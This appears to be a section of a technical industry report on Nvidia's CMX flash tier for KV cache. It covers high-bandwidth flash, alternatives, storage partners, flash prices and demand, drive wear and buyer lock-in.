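High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would put flash memory beside the GPU. It stacks flash chips much as HBM stacks faster memory and connects them to the GPU through a wide link. TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* reports stacks of up to 512 GB, with speeds from roughly 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s. A single stack could be at least 16 times as fast as CMX's 25 GB/s per GPU. But HBF is not yet on sale. ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026) reports that Sandisk has finished designing its first chip and plans samples for 2027.

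Li and colleagues tested whether HBF could replace SSDs for storing KV cache. They simulated servers with eight H100 or B200 GPUs, using the four Alibaba traces and five models with 4 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They tested two designs from a published roadmap. In the 2028 design, flash takes all the space beside the GPU, and slower GDDR7 memory replaces HBM. In the 2030 design, flash and HBM share the space equally. Every simulation used the same software, which treated HBF like a pool of SSDs.

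With HBF, average response time was 2 to 5.5 times as long as with SSDs, and the number of requests the servers could handle within their time limits fell by a factor of 1.1 to 2.7. In both designs, flash replaced half of the GPU's fast memory, so the GPU could work on fewer requests at once.

The flash itself had almost no effect on speed. If the GPU spends a fraction f of the total time waiting for flash, making the flash k times as fast shortens the total by

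f × (1 − 1/k)

When Li and colleagues made the flash 3.75 times as fast, response times improved by only 0.75% to 0.88%. This implies that flash accounted for about 1% of response time (f), so even infinitely fast flash could have saved no more than that.

HBF also had trouble with heat and wear. A stack reached its 80°C limit at 202 GB/s, far below its peak speed. The servers wrote 48 to 140 TB a day, more than either the HBF or the SSDs could sustain over their intended lives, and HBF would have worn out in 56% of the time. Nvidia's 16 TB per GPU would spread those writes over more than ten times as much flash as the 12 TB in this comparison, so wear should be a smaller problem for CMX.

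The study is good evidence against replacing SSDs with HBF, but weaker evidence against HBF in general. Inputs in the traces averaged only about 600 to 4,500 tokens, so the servers had little to load. With agents, loading would probably take a much larger share of the time. The result also depends on giving up fast memory for HBF. Li and colleagues cite another simulation, FlashAccel, which added six HBF stacks to a GPU with HBM and reported 2.54 times the throughput.

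They conclude that HBF is better suited to data that a GPU reads often and rarely changes, such as model weights and widely shared prompts. HBF is a poor match for paused agents, because their caches keep changing and they may resume on a different GPU.

### Is tiered storage the wrong problem?

Helton of Momento, which sells inference services, argues in *KV Cache Isn't a Caching Problem* that the industry pays too much attention to where it stores the cache. Caches are gigabytes in size, so sending one over the network takes far longer than a drive or memory chip takes to respond. Helton concludes that object storage is good enough and that operators should focus on predicting which cache a GPU will need and loading it early.

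Helton is right about much of this, and Nvidia's own claims depend on prestaging. But while loading data early can hide a delay, it doesn't increase the amount of data a network can carry. In the earlier coding-agent example, a fivefold gain required 22 GB/s for each GPU. If the storage supplied only 5 GB/s, requests would pile up however well the software predicted them. CMX's bandwidth is therefore Nvidia's best answer to Helton.

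In Helton's own example, a user returns from a coffee break with a question. Software can hardly predict when that will happen, so the user has to wait for the transfer. Helton treats 100 milliseconds as a typical loading time. At 12.5 GB/s, that is long enough to load the cache for about 3,800 tokens in the 80-layer model but 1.4 million in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the argument is much stronger for models with very small caches.

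### Can large labs build their own?

A large AI lab may have little reason to buy storage software for KV cache, because the software doesn't have to handle locks, updates or backup copies. A directory spread over the BlueFields in the GPU servers could record where each block is.

DeepSeek's experience supports this argument. Wu and colleagues built DualPath with about 5,000 lines of changes to DeepSeek's inference software, and DeepSeek's storage system, 3FS, could use the full 400 Gb/s of each server's link. But the company had already written both the software and 3FS.

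Cache transfers can also slow the model by delaying the short, frequent messages that GPUs exchange while running it. DeepSeek gives those messages a high-priority channel with about 99% of the network's bandwidth reserved, and cache traffic uses whatever bandwidth is idle. It also sends copies between a server's CPU and GPU memory through the network card, so that the same priorities apply.

A lab that writes its own software can still buy the hardware. It could run a simple block store on STX enclosures, so home-made software threatens Nvidia's storage partners more than Nvidia. Unlike a lab that serves only its own models, a cloud provider has to serve many models and keep customers' data apart, which makes a vendor-supported product more attractive.

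### Which option suits which service?

Elmeleegy presents compression, CPU memory and CMX as complements, and most large services will probably use more than one. The table lists the conditions that favour each.

| Option | Context and cache size | Length of pauses | Sharing between servers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed cache in GPU memory | all open sessions fit in HBM | seconds | little | few sessions per GPU |
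| CPU memory | active and paused caches fit in about 750 GB per GPU | seconds to minutes, or about an hour with very small caches | occasional | any |
| Local drives | long contexts that overflow CPU memory | minutes to hours | little | one server or a small cluster |
| Ordinary shared storage | small caches, or large ones that agents seldom reload | hours to days | many servers | small services, and labs with their own storage engineers |
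| High-bandwidth flash | text or weights that one GPU reads repeatedly | none | little | not yet on sale |
| CMX | long contexts with large caches | minutes to hours | many servers in one pod | hundreds of Rubin GPUs |

The choice between CMX and ordinary shared storage depends on how often agents resume and how much they load each time. DeepSeek's storage links gave each GPU 6.25 GB/s. At that speed, a GPU running the 80-layer model could load a typical coding agent's 39 GB cache about once every six seconds. The same context takes only 2.6 GB in DeepSeek-R1's 4-bit cache, so the GPU could load one every 0.4 seconds. An operator that needs to load caches faster than such links allow has a good reason to pay for CMX.

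## Who is building and buying it, and what does it do to flash demand?

Nvidia sells the BlueField-4 processors, the network equipment and much of the software for CMX, and publishes the STX reference design, but it does not sell CMX as a finished product. Manufacturers build the enclosures, flash makers supply the drives, and storage companies offer software to run on them. In the picture of a pod that Nvidia showed at CES, the flash enclosures are barely visible black boxes. Lockwood takes this as a sign that Nvidia is leaving storage to other companies.

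### What the partners have described

In its March press release, Nvidia named AIC, Supermicro and Quanta Cloud Technology as manufacturers of STX systems. It also named twelve storage companies that were "codesigning" infrastructure based on STX: Cloudian, DDN, Dell, Everpure, Hitachi Vantara, HPE, IBM, MinIO, NetApp, Nutanix, VAST Data and WEKA. "Codesigning" could mean anything from early talks to finished software.

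Lockwood compared what several partners had published about the platform, mostly around the January launch, and found that only VAST explained in any depth how its software would work with it.

| Company | What it described |
|---|---|
| VAST Data | storage software on the BlueField-4 in each GPU server, with a direct path from flash to GPU memory |
| DDN | BlueField-4 doing metadata, monitoring and control work, with no account of how this supports ICMS |
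| IBM | efficient sharing of KV cache through its Storage Scale software, with no account of how |
| Dell | storage products in development that would use BlueField-4 |
| Nutanix | future support for the platform |
| WEKA | an existing cache product "aligned" with the platform |
| Cloudian | a general connection between its products and the idea |

This comparison favours Lockwood's employer, VAST, and the other companies have had most of a year to catch up. MinIO, which is not in the comparison, has a cache product for a modified version of Dynamo, but its guides and benchmarks don't show it running on CMX hardware. VAST's account only describes its software, so it doesn't show the software running on CMX hardware either.

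Some partners may have little to gain from Nvidia's design. WEKA's cache product uses the drives inside GPU servers and the fast network between GPUs. Lockwood argues that moving the drives to separate enclosures would remove most of that advantage and force WEKA to send its data-protection traffic over a slower network. WEKA could instead attach a separate storage cluster with powerful CPUs, but it is unclear what the BlueFields would contribute in that setup. For some partners, "support for CMX" could therefore mean a fairly conventional storage system placed close to the GPUs.

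### Who plans to use it, and what has arrived

As of March, eight companies planned to adopt STX for context memory: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Mistral AI, Nebius, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Vultr. Nvidia calls them "early adopters" in the summary of its press release but describes only plans to adopt STX in the full text. Mistral develops models, and the others are cloud providers, most of which specialise in renting out GPUs.

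OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, which fits Lockwood's expectation that the largest labs will mostly write their own software for this purpose. The specialised clouds are still a large market. The investment bank Nomura thinks these clouds and SpaceX/xAI could together make 55% to 60% of Nvidia rack purchases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026).

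Nvidia promised partner systems for the second half of 2026. AIC and Supermicro have announced enclosures, but it is unclear how many CMX systems had reached customers by early December. The March press release gives no order sizes, prices or delivery dates for particular customers. Rubin racks can run without CMX, so their arrival at a cloud provider doesn't show that CMX systems were delivered too.

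The racks are arriving more slowly than analysts expected. Nvidia was starting to ship them in August and expected to sell $20 billion worth in its third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. In November, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported supply constraints. Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin-family GPUs that month from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, citing poor yields of the newest HBM, limited chip-packaging capacity at the manufacturer TSMC and the difficulty of cooling such dense systems. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 2026 Vera Rubin Rack Ramp Without a Volume Target* (2026) notes that the server maker ASUS planned to ship more Rubin racks in the fourth quarter but gave no quantities or customers.

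### What the flash might cost

The price of flash chips gives a rough idea of one part of the cost. At Huang's 16 TB per GPU, a rack of 72 GPUs needs

72 × 16 TB = 1,152 TB

A common flash chip holds 512 gigabits (64 GB), so this takes 18,000 chips. On 17 August such a chip cost $21.125 on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Spillover from HBM to NAND* (2026). At that price, the chips for one rack would have cost about $380,000. By mid-November the price had fallen to $14.30, according to Bank of America figures in TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026), which lowers the total to about $257,000.

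For comparison, TrendForce expects Nvidia's 72-GPU racks to bring in more than $710 billion in 2027, according to 界面's *机构：英伟达AI机柜产品世代交替，预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026). Dividing that by Nomura's forecast of 75,000 racks gives a rough average of $9.5 million each, since the two forecasts come from different firms. At that price, the flash chips would cost only about 3% to 4% as much as the rack.

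The complete tier costs more than its flash chips because an operator also pays for finished drives, enclosures, BlueFields, network ports and software. If it costs three times as much as the chips, it adds 8% to 12% to the price of the rack. The 1.3-fold throughput gain in the earlier coding-agent example, compared with a server that evicts caches after five minutes, would more than cover that cost. But an operator that could get the same gain from CPU memory it already owns would have no reason to buy the tier.

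### How much flash Rubin could need

Analysts mostly estimate total demand by multiplying the same 1,152 TB by a forecast of rack shipments. The bank Citi made the best-known estimate when the platform was still called ICMS. TweakTown's *Oh no* quotes it from a social media post, and Windows Central reports the same figures. Dolphin Research made a similar estimate for 2026. The table adds two calculations from Nomura's November forecasts. An exabyte (EB) is a million terabytes.

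| Forecast | Rubin racks | Flash for CMX | Share of world flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi, 2026 | 30,000 | 34.6 EB | 2.8% |
| Dolphin Research, 2026 | 39,000 | 44.8 EB | 4–5% of 2025 supply |
| Nomura's GPU forecast, 2026 | at most 22,600 | 26 EB | 2.1% |
| Citi, 2027 | 100,000 | 115.2 EB | 9.3% |
| Nomura's rack forecast, 2027 | at most 75,000 | 86 EB | about 5.5% |

Nomura also forecasts 60,000 racks for 2026, but most must be Blackwell systems, since 1.63 million Rubin GPUs would fill at most 22,600 racks. The 75,000 racks for 2027 will also include some Blackwell systems, because TrendForce expects demand for GB300 racks to last through the first half of that year. If two thirds of the 2027 racks are Rubin systems, CMX would need at most 58 EB, or less than 4% of world flash.

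Citi's 9.3% share for 2027 seems too high, even if Nvidia ships 100,000 Rubin racks. Citi's percentages imply a world flash total of about 1,240 EB in both years, but TrendForce expects flash supply to grow by 25–30% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). With that growth, Citi's 115.2 EB would be just over 7% of the total.

All these figures assume that every Rubin GPU gets the full 16 TB. In the earlier calculation from coding sessions, about 1.5 TB per GPU was enough to keep paused caches for an hour. If operators bought only that much, CMX would need about 2.4 EB in 2026, or 0.2% of the world total. Demand therefore depends more on how much flash operators buy per GPU than on which rack forecast is right. Some of the CMX flash would also replace flash otherwise bought for local drives or shared storage, so the net increase in demand would be smaller.

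Dolphin Research estimates that a Rubin rack already needs about 850 TB of flash for starting up and loading model weights. At full capacity, CMX would raise that to about 2,000 TB.

### What has moved flash prices

Flash makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 400% higher than a year earlier, although they shipped only 14% more bits, as Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports. Revenue per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high:

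5 ÷ 1.14 = 4.4

The five largest listed makers took in $86.25 billion in that quarter, according to TrendForce figures in IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026). The total excludes the Chinese maker YMTC, which is not listed.

CMX could have caused only a small part of that increase. In November, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) described a turning point after about 18 months of AI-driven gains. Prices had therefore been rising since about May 2025, eight months before Nvidia announced the platform and more than a year before it shipped Rubin racks.

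CMX also needs too little flash to explain most of the rise in data-centre demand. Counterpoint Research found that drives for servers and data centres took 48% of all flash bits shipped in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. An extra 22% of world output is about 270 EB a year, roughly ten times what CMX could need for all the Rubin GPUs in Nomura's 2026 forecast. Expectations of future demand may have added to the increase, since some customers buy early when they fear a shortage.

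TrendForce cites KV cache and the databases that AI systems search as reasons for higher demand in the third quarter. But the KV cache demand includes every service that keeps its cache on flash, including DeepSeek's, not just CMX.

In August, Korean reports credited Rubin and CMX with a recovery in flash spot prices. The 512-gigabit chip had gained 11.6% in three weeks, according to TrendForce. By November it cost about a third less than in August, even though Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin in volume. Demand from CMX was evidently too small or too slow to hold the price up.

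Evertiq attributes the turn mainly to Chinese cloud companies. They are short of GPUs, have large stocks of drives and compete fiercely on token prices, so they cut their 2027 orders by more than American cloud companies increased theirs. High prices have also weakened demand for phones and computers, and TrendForce expects brands to put less storage in each device.

TrendForce had expected contract prices, which large customers negotiate in advance, to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In November, TrendForce lowered that forecast to 8–13% and predicted that prices would fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and possibly by more later in the year. It expects flash makers to raise their capital spending by 26.7%, to $29.9 billion, in 2027.

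Spot prices may not reflect what large cloud companies pay. *낸드 고점론에 선 그은 샌디스크…"시장 작동 방식 달라졌다"* (박, 2026) reports that Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, said in December that customers who need many exabytes of data-centre drives do not go to the spot market. Goeckeler has an interest in playing down the fall in spot prices, but there is evidence for the claim. According to Counterpoint Research, eight customers have committed to about half of Sandisk's output for its 2027 financial year and about two thirds for the following year. TrendForce estimates that long-term contracts cover half of the industry's supply for 2027.

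These contracts protect large buyers from shortages but can also keep them paying high prices after the market falls. A smaller cloud provider that buys CMX drives in 2027 could benefit more from a glut. Cost is a pressing concern for both. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published before the market turned, estimated that working memory and flash would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

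### Why rewriting wears out the drives

A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. To write or erase the cell, the drive applies a high voltage that pushes electrons through the insulator. Each write-erase cycle slightly damages the insulator, and eventually the cell can no longer hold its charge reliably. Reading causes far less wear.

Flash cells that store more bits usually wear out sooner. A three-bit cell (TLC) has to distinguish eight levels of charge, and a four-bit cell (QLC) has to distinguish 16, so a smaller error can corrupt the data in QLC. QLC drives offer more capacity for the money, but they are less suitable for a cache that is constantly rewritten.

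Drives also write more data than software sends them. A drive can write small pages but can erase only large blocks of many pages. If some pages in a block are still in use, the drive has to copy them elsewhere before erasing the block. KV cache could need much less of this copying, because software can often identify data that will expire together, such as the cache of one agent session. If the drive keeps that data in the same blocks, it can later erase them without copying anything first.

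Manufacturers state endurance in drive writes per day, the number of times a customer can fill the whole drive each day over its rated life, usually five years. The earlier coding-agent example gives a rough idea of what CMX needs. Each call adds 1,089 tokens to the cache and takes 1.04 seconds of GPU time if the old context is still stored. In the 80-layer model, a GPU that is always busy would produce

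1,089 × 327,680 bytes ÷ 1.04 seconds = 343 MB per second

or about 30 TB a day. If Dynamo copied all of it to CMX, the GPU's 16 TB share of flash would receive 1.9 drive writes per day. A drive rated for one write per day over five years would reach its limit in about 2.7 years. With Nvidia's 4-bit number format, the rate would fall to about 0.5 per day, and operators could reduce it further by not storing blocks that no request will reuse.

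The simulation by Li and colleagues gives similar results. If the simulated servers' daily writes went to 128 TB of flash, the CMX share of eight GPUs, they would amount to 0.4 to 1.1 drive writes per day, though Rubin GPUs would produce cache faster than the older GPUs in the simulation.

A smaller flash tier wears out faster. With 1.5 TB per GPU, the same 30 TB a day would mean 20 drive writes per day, far more than ordinary data-centre drives can sustain. An operator that wants a smaller tier would have to be much more selective about what it stores. Nvidia's 16 TB therefore looks less excessive when wear is considered as well as capacity.

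In July, Kioxia announced a drive for this use, the CM10. It supports CMX and comes in versions rated for one or three drive writes per day (Mellor, 2026, *Kioxia launches KV caching SSD and AI-focussed fingernail drive*). The three-write version would be enough for the example above. Capacities range from 1.6 to 61.44 TB, and the drive supports Flexible Data Placement, a standard feature that lets software group data likely to expire together.

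Kioxia's CM10 can read at up to 28.4 GB/s. An STX server would need only about 17 GB/s from each of its 24 drives to use its full network speed. Micron and Samsung have announced TLC drives with nearly the same read speed as the CM10. Mellor notes that Kioxia does not specify how many bits each CM10 cell stores.

### How dependent does a buyer become?

A CMX buyer already depends on Nvidia for GPUs, and each Rubin server comes with a BlueField-4. The storage tier adds more BlueFields and Nvidia's Ethernet equipment and DOCA software. Buyers can choose among several drive makers and at least three enclosure makers, but the enclosures are all built around BlueField-4.

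Buyers could have even less choice if Nvidia insisted on the design Huang described in January. Lockwood thinks AIC would then be the only supplier of enclosures and VAST the only supplier of commercial software. But the 24-drive STX servers from Quanta and Supermicro suggest that Nvidia is not that strict about hardware.

Nvidia points to its work on open software and standards. In August it announced that it would open-source cuFile, software that lets GPUs read and write storage directly. Mellor (2026) reports in *FMS Storage Ticker* that Nvidia also leads Storage-Next, an initiative in which more than 40 storage and flash companies are to agree on how GPU-driven storage should work and turn the results into open standards. DDN is already testing a related Nvidia framework in which the GPU itself requests data from storage.

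These efforts do little to open CMX, because open cuFile code would not let another company's processor replace BlueField-4. Storage-Next might eventually produce standards that cover this kind of system, but Nvidia leads the initiative and the standards are still a goal. The protocol between GPU servers and flash enclosures, NVMe over Fabrics, is already an open standard rather than Nvidia's own.

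CMX is easier to leave than an ordinary storage system because its data doesn't have to be copied. A company that replaces its file storage has to copy every file, which can take months. An operator leaving CMX can send new KV cache blocks to a different store and let the old ones expire, though this requires some extra prefill. The operator would still have paid for the BlueField enclosures, but might be able to use them for other kinds of storage.

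Storage companies have more to lose than their customers. Lockwood would not be surprised if Nvidia built basic CMX software into Dynamo's block manager. Nvidia's storage partners would then have to persuade customers to pay for features that a cache hardly needs, such as data protection or file access.

The chipmaker Marvell is developing an alternative, Photonic Fabric, that uses memory instead of flash. It would connect processors in several racks to as much as 32 TB of shared memory over optical links up to 50 metres long. Marvell claims two to three times the token throughput, according to Mellor's August report. Although 32 TB is much less than the 18,432 TB in Nvidia's plan for a pod, it would hold more than 700 contexts of 131,072 tokens for the 80-layer model, and many more for models with compressed caches. An operator with short pauses between requests might therefore be able to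 do without flash.
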